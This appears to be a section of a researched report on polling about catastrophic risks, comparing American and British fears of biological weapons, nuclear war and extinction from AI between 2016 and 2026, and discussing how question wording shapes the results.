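The Chapman University Survey of American Fears, conducted by the polling company SSRS (*Survey of American Fears Methods Report 2025*, 2025), measures fear of biological warfare separately from fear of pandemics. In 2025, 52.3% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of biological warfare, and 45.2% of a new pandemic or major epidemic (*The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11*, 2025). Fear of biological warfare was almost level with fear of Russia using nuclear weapons (53.7%) and slightly above fear of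 North Korea doing so (49.8%). It had barely changed from 52.5% the year before (*Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)*, 2025).

These figures complicate the usual finding that the public ranks disease far below nuclear war. People fear a biological weapon about as much as a nuclear one when the pollster names it and they rate each danger separately. However, the word "warfare" suggests an attack by a state, and the survey did not ask about laboratory accidents.

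*Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* (Lucas, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 800 registered voters by Defend Forgotten America, an interested party that campaigns for rural areas and small cities. The article, in the conservative Daily Signal, names no outside polling company. The survey found 29% extremely concerned about a biological attack, compared with 37% concerned about terrorism in general and 35% about the spread of nuclear weapons. Only 9% thought the country was extremely prepared for a biological threat, and 86% favoured more federal spending on preparedness. The United States was in conflict with Iran at the time, and worries about Iranian agents may have raised all the figures for terrorism.

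*Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, offers a better model for the public polls. It randomly assigned participants to questions about laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information, and gave a definition and an example of each. Three of its four branches used the same question templates and changed only the type of risk, so differences in the answers could be traced to the risk rather than the wording. A pollster could do the same with a national sample and add a version about natural outbreaks.

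### Mirror life and AI-assisted weapons

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and researchers had begun to consider building bacteria entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through soil and water and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe.

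Some of them had been working towards mirror life themselves, much like the biologists who paused their own DNA experiments in 1974. But no public fight on the scale of the Cambridge hearings followed, and pollsters seem not to have asked about the subject. A poll would be hard to interpret because few respondents would know what mirror life is, and explaining it would mean describing the possible catastrophe before asking whether they were worried, which could influence their answers.

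AI-assisted weapons are easier to imagine, and specialists were already concerned about them. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warned that rapid technological change can make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, deliver and use. In September 2025 the Bullfinch Group polled 2,000 American adults online for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. In the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% thought AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, 17% did not and 20% were unsure.

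The 63% is a poor estimate of how many Americans expect AI to help someone build a biological weapon, because the question's examples were "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Someone who believed that criminals would use AI for blackmail but had never thought about engineered viruses should have answered yes. The question was also only about what AI "could" be used for, so people could answer yes without thinking such uses were likely. The bioterrorism poll of March 2026 asked about biological attacks without mentioning AI, so the two results can't be combined to measure fear of AI-assisted attacks.

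### Why engineered disease causes less alarm

Specialists in catastrophic risk generally consider engineered pandemics more dangerous than natural ones and place them among the gravest threats to humanity. Much of the public seems less alarmed, at least when ranking possible causes of human extinction. Part of the difference may come from how surveys word the risks they list, since Americans are more afraid of "biological warfare" than of a "new pandemic". A respondent who reads "a pandemic" in the 2020s is likely to think of Covid-19 rather than a weapon designed to kill most of the people it infects.

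People also lack a famous example of the kind of biological disaster that specialists fear. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but the anthrax letters killed five people. More serious incidents are little known. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If people judge danger by the examples they can recall, these incidents will have little influence on their views.

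Covid-19 apparently didn't fill this gap, even for people who believe it came from a laboratory, which suggests that a vivid example can also reassure. Covid-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, and people who lived through it may now picture a pandemic as a miserable few years with vaccines at the end. That memory would make another pandemic seem more likely, but not extinction, which fits the British results.

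Partisan conflict is a weaker explanation. It can't account for the British ranking, because the same share of Conservative and Labour voters, 30%, picked a pandemic. It may matter more in the United States, where arguments about laboratories are often about blame. Rasmussen asked people whether they were familiar with gain-of-function research, then whether Anthony Fauci, the best-known American health official of the pandemic, had told the truth about the government's funding of it, and 43% said he had not. Belief in a laboratory leak did not necessarily turn people against the research. In the Hill-HarrisX poll, 58% of Republicans wanted it to continue, although Republicans were more inclined than Democrats to think a laboratory had caused the pandemic.

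## 2022 to 2026: war revives the fear of nuclear weapons

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and President Vladimir Putin soon put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. YouGov had asked Britons a month before the invasion what was most likely to cause human extinction, and it repeated the question shortly after the invasion. The two polls form a natural experiment, because the same pollster asked the same question before and after an event the researchers did not control.

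### Before and after the invasion

In January, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war as one of up to three likely causes of extinction. After the invasion, YouGov found that 61% did. The figures for other causes did not change much. Climate change had been level with nuclear war but was now 20 points behind, at 41%. Support for a government contingency plan for nuclear war rose eight points to 87%, while support for the survey's other plans did not rise similarly. If the second sample was about as large as the first, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points.

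The change was also fast. YouGov (2023) dated the second survey to February 2022, which would put it within days of the invasion. Hardly anyone can have learned much about nuclear weapons in that time, and the population was no older. If fear had declined after 1991 because people had forgotten the Cold War, it should have taken longer to return. It seems more likely that many Britons already believed nuclear war could end humanity but had stopped thinking about it.

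The experiment has no control group, and it can't separate the effect of the invasion from the effects of Putin's threats or the news coverage. The crisis had also begun before the January survey, so its full effect may have been more than 18 points.

People had changed their minds about what might end humanity, but the share of Britons who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime was almost the same in 2023 as before, at no more than 11%.

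Polling of Americans allows a rougher before-and-after comparison. Since 2019, AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, has asked a probability sample how concerned they are that certain nuclear programmes directly threaten the United States. Between 18 and 21 February 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, 43% were extremely or very concerned about Iran's programme and 45% about North Korea's. A month later the figures were 48% and 51%. Fear of Russia may have made other countries' nuclear programmes seem more threatening too. But each rise is close to what chance could produce, and North Korea was also testing missiles that year.

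### Room for other worries

In Britain, the 18-point rise in concern about nuclear war did not come at the expense of other worries, and climate change lost only a point. The format allowed this, because anyone who had ticked fewer than three boxes could add nuclear war without giving anything up. But people could also have dropped climate change if it had come to seem less important, and on balance few did. The result counts against a strong version of the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, where a new fear quickly drives out the old ones.

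The *Munich Security Index 2023* (2023), based on the Munich Security Conference's yearly survey, measures concern more directly and similarly concluded that fears raised by the war "only add to, not replace" existing ones about China and the climate. Twenty of the risks scored higher than in the previous survey and only a few scored lower, among them Covid-19, which was receding anyway.

The results fit the hypothesis slightly better over a longer period. The share of people who consider climate change an imminent risk to their country has fallen since 2021 in both the G7 and the large emerging economies surveyed, and it reached a new low in November 2025, according to the Munich Security Conference. Its analysts mention the many political and economic crises of those years as background. But fear of nuclear weapons is unlikely to be the cause, because by then it had fallen back in the rankings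 too.

### How far the fear faded

Alarm about war faded quickly after most Cold War crises, but much of it lasted in Britain after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2023, 55% of Britons picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, six points below the peak but 12 above the level before the invasion. *A wake up call for the world*, by the disarmament group CND, reported that the figure was 62% in a YouGov poll in January 2025. Field (2025), in *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, dates the poll to 20–21 January and gives a sample of 2,225 adults.

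The Munich Security Conference's surveys show a similar dip and recovery in the G7. *Munich Security Index 2024* (2024) found that concern about the use of nuclear weapons peaked in 2022 and fell in 2023 but stayed above its 2021 level. *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025) found that concern had risen again by November 2024, when the risk ranked eight places higher than in 2021. While that survey was under way, Russia loosened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of missile at Ukraine, which may explain the rise.

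A year later the risk was back at its 2021 rank. Trade wars and disinformation had moved up the list, which may explain part of the fall. Ranks can also be volatile. In Brazil, China, India and South Africa combined, the use of nuclear weapons went from ten places above its 2021 rank to four places below it in a single year. No British extinction poll from after November 2025 is available to show whether the 62% has fallen too.

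Americans' fear of a Russian nuclear attack has clearly declined since the first weeks of the war, but it hasn't disappeared. AP-NORC asked the same questions in March 2022 and February 2026.

| Extremely or very concerned about Russia using nuclear weapons against | March 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 61% | 43% |
| Other countries in Europe | 50% | 32% |
| The United States | 45% | 36% |
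| The area where the respondent lives | 31% | 26% |

Concern fell most for the places closest to the fighting. The five-point fall in concern for respondents' own areas could be due to chance. AP-NORC's *Concerns about nuclear weapons* (2022) also reported that 47% of respondents were highly concerned about the United States being drawn into a war with Russia.

The share of Americans who said the war had increased the possibility of nuclear weapons being used somewhere fell from 71% to 49%. This result is harder to interpret because the question is about a change. After four years, some people may have got used to the higher risk and answered that the war "hasn't made a difference".

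YouGov (2025) found a smaller decline. In a survey of 1,148 Americans that began on 30 October, 65% were very or somewhat concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, compared with 69% in March 2022, a difference within the margin of error. YouGov's total includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, whereas AP-NORC's figures exclude them, so strong fear may have weakened into milder fear without changing YouGov's total much.

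In the same survey, 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years and 37% thought it unlikely. About half (52%) believed the chance was greater than ten years earlier, and only 9% believed it was smaller. President Trump had just announced that the country would resume nuclear testing, which may have raised these figures. Yet 52% had never considered what they would do in a nuclear attack. In the early 1980s, worry about nuclear war was also widespread, but people gave it little thought and made few preparations.

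### A great-power war or a hostile state with the bomb

Polls about "nuclear weapons" often measure fear of a hostile government with a few bombs rather than of a war between great powers. An attack by such a government would be a disaster for a city or region, but it is much less likely than a great-power war to end civilization.

In AP-NORC's February 2026 poll of 1,133 adults, 52% were extremely or very concerned about Russia's nuclear programme as a direct threat, 51% about North Korea's, 49% about China's and 48% about Iran's. The margin of error was 4 points, so the four countries are practically tied, even though Russia has thousands of warheads, North Korea has a few dozen and Iran has none. If respondents had been thinking about how much damage each country could do, Russia should have been far ahead.

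Respondents seem to have been thinking about which governments they distrust. In YouGov's November survey, 84% were concerned about North Korea "possessing" nuclear weapons and 76% about Pakistan, but only 30% were concerned about France or about Britain, each of which has more warheads than Pakistan. Nearly half (49%) were concerned about their own country having them.

Concern about Iran's nuclear programme has also risen after events that had little to do with the programme itself. In AP-NORC's polls, it has mostly stayed between 43% and 50%. It reached 56% in January 2020, just after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and 57% in November 2023, a month after Hamas, which Iran backs, attacked Israel. In July 2025, three weeks after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, it was 50%.

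Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026) reports that 80% of Americans considered it very important to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Only preventing international terrorism scored higher, at 83%. Stopping the spread of these weapons has ranked among the top three goals in all eight surveys since 2001, including in years when few Americans were probably thinking much about nuclear war. The question is about what the government should do, so a person who isn't frightened at all could reasonably call the goal very important.

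The 80% figure also does not show support for attacking Iran. Semafor's *Americans see thwarting nuclear weapons as top US priority* (2026) said the figure could help Trump make the case for the war, but noted that most Americans disapproved of the strikes in other polls. In AP-NORC's survey, 60% gave high priority to cooperating with international efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The end of New START

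New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550. Its expiry mattered mainly for the danger of a great-power war, so one might have expected it to revive fear of such a war in particular.

In a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered US voters on 8–9 January, 72% thought that removing all limits would make the United States less secure, and 91% wanted a new deal that kept the limits or cut the arsenals further. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for arms control, commissioned the poll with ReThink Media and published the results in *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*. The respondents gave their preferences after hearing about the treaty, and many of them had probably not been thinking about it before.

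When the U.S.-Russia nuclear treaty expired, 62% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about nuclear conflict involving the United States, Russia or China, but only 27% were very concerned. These figures come from *As U.S.-Russia Nuke Deal Expires, 2/3 Of U.S. Voters ‘Concerned’* (2026), published by Issues & Insights, a conservative-leaning opinion site that polls with the firm TIPP. The poll question is one of the few recent ones that are plainly about a great-power war.

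The 62% is close to the 65% who were concerned about experiencing a nuclear war in YouGov's November survey, and to the 64% of registered voters who were concerned about Russia using nuclear weapons in a Quinnipiac poll reported in Mahoning Matters' *Are Americans worried about Russia using nuclear weapons?*. The three questions differ too much to form a trend, but there is no sign of a jump in February. AP-NORC's poll took place two weeks after the expiry, and concern about a Russian attack was well below its 2022 level. The treaty's end had no immediate visible effects, which may explain why there was no jump.

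### The war with Iran

American and Israeli forces began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Gallup and AP-NORC had finished their surveys earlier that month, so they measured opinion before the war.

YouGov's questions about which countries have nuclear weapons provide the closest available comparison of opinion before and after the war began. In late July, YouGov (2026) found that 85% of Americans were concerned about North Korea having them, 72% about Pakistan and 64% about Israel. The figures had been 84%, 76% and 64% the previous November, so concern about these countries had hardly changed five months into the war. In July, 82% were also concerned about Iran, but YouGov's published November results have no figure for Iran, so the war's effect on fear of an Iranian bomb is unknown.

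The war doesn't seem to have reassured many people about Iran either. In April, only 25% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that Iran would keep a promise not to pursue nuclear weapons, according to Napolitan News Service's *25% Say It's Likely Iran Will Honor Promise* (2026).

### Expecting a world war again

In March 2026, two weeks into the war, YouGov (2026) reported that 53% of Britons thought another world war was likely within five to ten years, up 12 points since April 2025. The share who thought it "very likely" had doubled to 16%, and UnHerd (2026) reported that the share who thought it unlikely had fallen from 42% to 32%.

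Much of the rise probably came before the war with Iran. The polling firm Public First asked a similar question in March 2025 and again for Politico in a poll published on 13 February 2026, two weeks before the first strikes. Ross (2026) reported in *Western countries see World War III coming* that expectations had already risen sharply. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported some of the poll's figures.

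| Expected a world war | Within | Spring 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (Public First) | Five years | 30% | 43% |
| United States (Public First) | Five years | 38% | 46% |
| Germany (Public First) | Five years | 25% | 23% |
| Britain (YouGov) | Five to ten years | 41% | 53% |

Public First found a 13-point rise in Britain before the war with Iran, and YouGov found a 12-point rise over a similar period that included the war's first two weeks. The war may have added very little to the rise. By February, Britons had already seen American forces capture Venezuela's president and Trump press a NATO ally to give up Greenland. But Germans had seen the same news and their expectations of a world war did not rise, so events alone can't explain the British increase.

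The 46% of Americans who expected a world war within five years is almost the same as the 47% in July 1960. But even in 1976, a calm year, 43% expected one within ten years. Apparently, many people will say a world war is likely even when few are protesting or worrying much about it. Neither the recent questions nor the old ones mention nuclear weapons, so it is unclear how many respondents have a nuclear war in mind.

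The latest large survey, which Ipsos (2026) reported in November 2026, covers 30 countries. In it, 81% of respondents thought the world had become more dangerous over the past year, and 64% expected another major conflict involving global powers within 25 years. The 64% doesn't show that people in these countries are more pessimistic than the British, because answers during the Cold War depended strongly on the time span asked about. Among the threats Ipsos asked about, respondents were most likely to see disinformation as a real threat (77%), followed by hacking (76%).

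## 2016 to 2026: artificial intelligence joins the list of feared causes of extinction

In 2016, when YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% picked "robots/artificial intelligence". That figure had risen only to 7% by February 2022, when the invasion of Ukraine pushed nuclear war up to 61%. YouGov (2023) found that the share choosing AI had reached 17% about 15 months later, and that no other cause on the list had risen in that time.

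### From 5% to 17% in Britain

The ten-point rise was almost certainly real if YouGov's samples were about as large as the 1,747 adults it surveyed in January 2022, because chance would rarely produce a difference of more than three points between samples of that size. AI still came well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

In 2016 an AI program called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and later programs learned to write passable prose. But few people outside the field used such systems until November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking researchers to pause work on certain large AI systems for at least six months. Two months later, leading figures in the field warned publicly that AI could cause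 human extinction.

YouGov's polls were too far apart to show which of these events mattered most. Trying a chatbot may have alarmed some people, and reading that its makers feared it may have alarmed others. Fear of AI grew without a disaster, much as fear of recombinant DNA had in the 1970s. Fear of nuclear war rose 18 points within weeks in 2022, but only after Russia invaded Ukraine.

AI did not necessarily displace the older threats, even though concern about nuclear war fell by six points over the same 15 months and concern about climate change by three. Concern about nuclear war was coming down from its peak after the invasion, as one would expect when a crisis drags on. The format also let many people add AI without dropping another threat.

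YouGov's question about contingency plans suggests that Britons had begun to take AI more seriously before 2022. The share who thought the government should have a realistic plan for a threat from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. The 17-point rise between 2016 and 2022 came while AI gained only two points as a likely cause of extinction. A question that lets people choose only three threats will miss this kind of change, because a threat can go from absurd to plausible without entering someone's top three.

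In 2023 about as many Britons wanted a plan for AI as wanted one for volcanoes and tsunamis (64%) or meteorites (62%), but far more wanted plans for nuclear threats (88%) and pandemics (87%). At least 47% of Britons wanted a plan for AI but did not pick it as a likely cause of extinction. In another YouGov survey, 52% said their first thoughts about AI were of everyday effects, such as how it might affect jobs and society, while 17% said they thought first of its apocalyptic potential.

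### The statement of May 2023

The extinction warning came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, and the heads of three companies building AI systems, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said he wanted people to be reassured that the government was "looking very carefully at this".

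The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants tighter control of AI, reported in 2023 that 70% of American voters agreed with the statement. It also found that 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86% believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

The 70% agreement does not show that people feared AI as much as nuclear war. The signatories listed the three risks together without ranking them or giving probabilities, so someone who thought AI was a tenth as likely as nuclear war to end humanity could still agree that both deserved attention. Nobody asked respondents what they would give up to make AI a priority, which also made it easier to agree. The British results suggest how far support for action can exceed fear of extinction, since 64% wanted a government plan for AI and 17% considered it a likely cause of extinction.

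Some people may have rejected the wording for reasons unrelated to AI. The statement left out climate change, which Britons ranked second among the causes of extinction, ahead of pandemics. Critics thought the omission would put off people who considered climate change the obvious example and make the warning look politically slanted. A poll that reports only the share who agree doesn't distinguish these people from those who think the risk from AI isn't real.

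### Nine threats compared

YouGov had already compared AI with other threats in the United States in April 2023, a few weeks before the statement. It began by polling 20,810 adults about AI. When asked how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

Readers objected that the earlier questions might have influenced the answers. Respondents had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether to support the pause proposed in the open letter, and the pause question quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". So between 7 and 11 April YouGov surveyed another 1,000 adult citizens. This survey started with the chance of humanity ending for any reason, moved the pause question later, and let people say it was impossible for AI to end the human race, which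 10% did. Again, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

The new survey covered eight other threats. Nuclear weapons and a world war tied for first, with 66% of respondents at least somewhat concerned that each would end humanity. A pandemic followed at 53%, climate change at 52% and AI at 46%. AI was ahead of an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). The margin of error was about three points, so chance could explain AI's four-point lead over an act of God but not the 20-point gap between AI and nuclear weapons.

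Nuclear war effectively appeared on the list twice, because most people now presumably imagine a world war as a nuclear one. The overlap did not reduce either figure, since respondents could be concerned about as many threats as they liked, and one in ten were concerned about all nine.

When YouGov asked how likely each threat was to wipe out humanity, the order changed somewhat. Nuclear weapons again came first, with 70% calling this at least somewhat likely, followed by a world war at 67%. But 62% considered an act of God likely to end humanity, 20 points more than the share who were concerned about it. Presumably some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it. For AI the two figures were almost the same, with 44% considering it likely to end humanity and 46% concerned about it.

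These numbers are easier to interpret as a ranking than as a measure of fear. Before YouGov had mentioned any cause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. A few minutes later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone worried about one way for humanity to end should also be worried about humanity ending, so at least 23% of the sample gave inconsistent answers. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to judge a detailed scenario more probable than the general event that includes it. If naming a cause is enough to raise concern, a poll about AI alone will exaggerate how much people normally worry about it. A comparison of nine threats is less vulnerable to this problem because naming each threat raises concern about all of them, though perhaps not equally.

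People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were much more concerned about AI ending humanity than people who never used them (63% against 37%). The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). This counts against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people less worried about it, at least in 2023, when the tools were new. But younger people were more worried about AI than older people and presumably more likely to use it, so age may explain most of the difference.

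### The American rankings of 2025

AI seemed to come fairly close to nuclear weapons in the April 2023 ratings, but much less close in August and September 2025, when YouGov asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, as it had been asking Britons since 2016. The August figures come from the poll of 1,128 adult citizens described earlier, and the September figures from YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a survey of 1,101 adult citizens on 25–27 September.

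| Among the most likely causes of extinction | August 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 34% | 35% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 14% |
| Don't know | 10% | 14% |

AI's drop from fifth place to seventh in six weeks doesn't show that Americans had become less afraid of it. After adjusting for how YouGov weighted the two samples, chance could produce a difference of up to about four points in AI's share, and the polls found a difference of about that size. The four-point fall for nuclear war is comfortably within the margin of error.

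The surveys also presented the ranking in different contexts. In August it came first in the published results of a survey about AI. In September it followed ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which YouGov asked because some Christians had predicted that believers would ascend to heaven on 23 September. Those questions may have made people more likely to choose a religious apocalypse and less likely to choose robots. Together, the polls put AI at around 14%, close to the British figure of 2023 and about 40 points behind nuclear war.

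Fear of extinction was also a small part of what Americans disliked about AI. In the August survey, 36% thought that its drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits, more than twice the share who considered it a likely cause of extinction. Another 25% thought that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

YouGov does not appear to have published a 2026 version of this ranking in either country, so no poll directly shows whether the events of 2026 changed AI's place on the list. The answer has to come from surveys with other questions.

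### Flat for three years

The most useful of these is YouGov's April 2023 question about AI causing the end of the human race, because YouGov repeated it almost word for word. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The total of 45% was one point lower than in 2023.

The share of people who worried that AI would end humanity did not change between 2023 and 2026, although AI itself changed enormously. In 2023 most people knew it as a chatbot that made things up, but by 2026 it was writing much of the world's software and many Americans used it every week. In the April 2026 survey, 10% thought AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it was at least somewhat likely to become so.

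Americans were still changing their minds about AI. Pollsters at Quinnipiac University in Connecticut, who call random telephone numbers, asked several of the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the March survey of 1,397 adults, who were considerably gloomier than people had been a year earlier. Quinnipiac repeated one of the questions in September 2026.

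| Americans' views of AI | April 2023 | April 2025 | Spring 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned it will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | – | 45% | – |
| Will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | – | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| Likely to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | – | 56% | 70% | – |
| Concerned it may make their own job obsolete (Quinnipiac, employed people) | – | 21% | 30% | – |

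Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, Americans began to expect more harm from AI in ordinary life, especially at work. Their worry about extinction apparently did not increase, although YouGov's two polls were three years apart and could have missed a rise and fall in between. The two kinds of worry seem largely separate. People can learn about job losses from a colleague who has been laid off, but everyday life gives them few clues about whether an AI system will escape human control.

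In another survey of 2,177 adult citizens, conducted between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. In total, 41% were concerned, slightly fewer than for AI a month later, though the difference could be due to chance. The result is strange because nuclear weapons are a technology too, and in April 2023, 66% had been concerned about them ending humanity. Many respondents probably took "technology" to mean phones and computers and didn't think of nuclear weapons.

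### The warnings and polls of September 2026

In September 2026 the risk of extinction from AI became a major news story. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety covered both events in its newsletter that month and reported a surge of public attention to AI risk.

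Several pollsters asked about AI over the next two weeks. The first results to attract attention came from a Politico poll. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), an article for the technology site Futurism, reported that most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity. Two articles from 16 September probably describe the same poll. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) put the figure at 63%, while *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

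"Terrified" is a strong word for this result. People who see a risk that AI could destroy humanity may consider it small or distant and not feel frightened. In June, before the warnings, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and few of them considered AI a leading political issue. The difference between 27% and 63% may reflect September's news, but it may just as easily reflect the use of "likely" rather than "could" in the question.

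On 18 September CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Such harm can fall far short of extinction, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian or a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. CBS also found that people were optimistic about AI's contribution to science and wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it.

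In a YouGov survey of Americans for The Economist on 18–21 September, published as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". That is about four in ten Americans, if the three groups were about the same size as in YouGov's other surveys that year. The question did not limit the risks to extinction, so people could also have been thinking of unemployment or fake videos.

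The highest figure came on 30 September, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) is one of the articles that based their headlines on the combined 73%.

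### What the 73% measures

The 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% six months later does not show that fear of extinction rose by that much, because the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked whether AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. Someone who thinks AI will probably be safe can still be concerned about what it could potentially do, so the difference in wording would have produced a large gap even if nobody had changed their mind.

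YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it in April. Only about 2% gave no opinion in the Quinnipiac poll. Among people who gave an opinion, the totals were about 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac. This narrows the gap from 28 points to about 20, assuming the unsure would have split the same way as everyone else.

A better comparison for the Quinnipiac question is the AI Policy Institute's finding in 2023 that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The institute asked voters about belief, whereas Quinnipiac asked all adults about concern. Even so, three years before Coxon resigned, about three-quarters of Americans already seem to have accepted that AI could threaten humanity. The 73% can't be used as evidence of a rise unless Quinnipiac repeats the question.

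When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Some of the 73% may therefore fear engineered viruses or nuclear war made worse by AI, rather than a machine that turns against people.

Responses to Quinnipiac's question about the pace of development were more moderate than the headlines. Only 30% thought American companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% thought they should slow down. The CBS poll found the same preference for slowing down over stopping.

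### A steady rise or a September jump

To show that the September warnings frightened people, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after them, as YouGov did in Britain when Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody seems to have published such a pair of results about extinction from AI. In March, Quinnipiac reported no question about human survival. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers a survey that put the same core questions about AI to probability samples of about 1,300 Americans in February–March and again in June–July. Repeating the questions makes the survey well suited to measuring such a change, but both rounds ended before the warnings, so only another round could capture their effect.

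In the one Quinnipiac question available for both March and September, the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%, after rising by 11 points in the year before. If the warnings had made people more hostile to AI in general, this figure should have gone up. But the question may be a poor measure of fear of catastrophe, because someone can fear that AI will end civilization in ten years and still find it useful in daily life.

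YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, is the best evidence that fear of extinction itself has risen. Concern had risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but had hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). If liberals make up about a quarter of the population and nobody else changed their mind, their 19-point rise would lift the national figure by about five points, to roughly 50%.

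Some of that rise probably came before September. In YouGov's survey of February and March 2026, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to worry that a technology would end the human race (46% against 37%). Liberals and Democrats are different groups, but they overlap enough to suggest that a gap had opened by then. Other groups may have become less worried, which would have kept the national total at about 45% until April, and the total may then have risen over the summer or in September.

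The polls suggest that Americans became more pessimistic about AI's everyday effects between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, while concern about extinction stayed flat overall until April 2026 and then rose somewhat, mostly among liberals. The September warnings may well have contributed to this rise, and YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" that month, but the size of the warnings' effect is unknown. British opinion may have moved in the same direction. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, also in September, but "impact" covers much more than extinction.

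### Whether AI has overtaken nuclear war

Some polls seem to show that Americans now fear AI more than nuclear war. Quinnipiac's 73% for AI is higher than the 65% of Americans who in November 2025 were concerned about experiencing a nuclear war, and the 62% who were concerned about nuclear conflict when New START expired in February 2026. The share who were "very concerned" was also higher for AI (38%) than for nuclear conflict (27%).

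These comparisons are weak because they rely on answers to three different questions. People concerned about experiencing a nuclear war are concerned about their own lives, and they could fear a war that most of humanity would survive. Nobody asked whether nuclear weapons "could potentially threaten human survival". In 2023, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, which is a stronger claim, so at least 73% would probably have agreed with the milder one.

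Whenever YouGov has asked about both threats in the same survey, nuclear war has been well ahead.

| Survey | Format | Nuclear war or weapons | AI |
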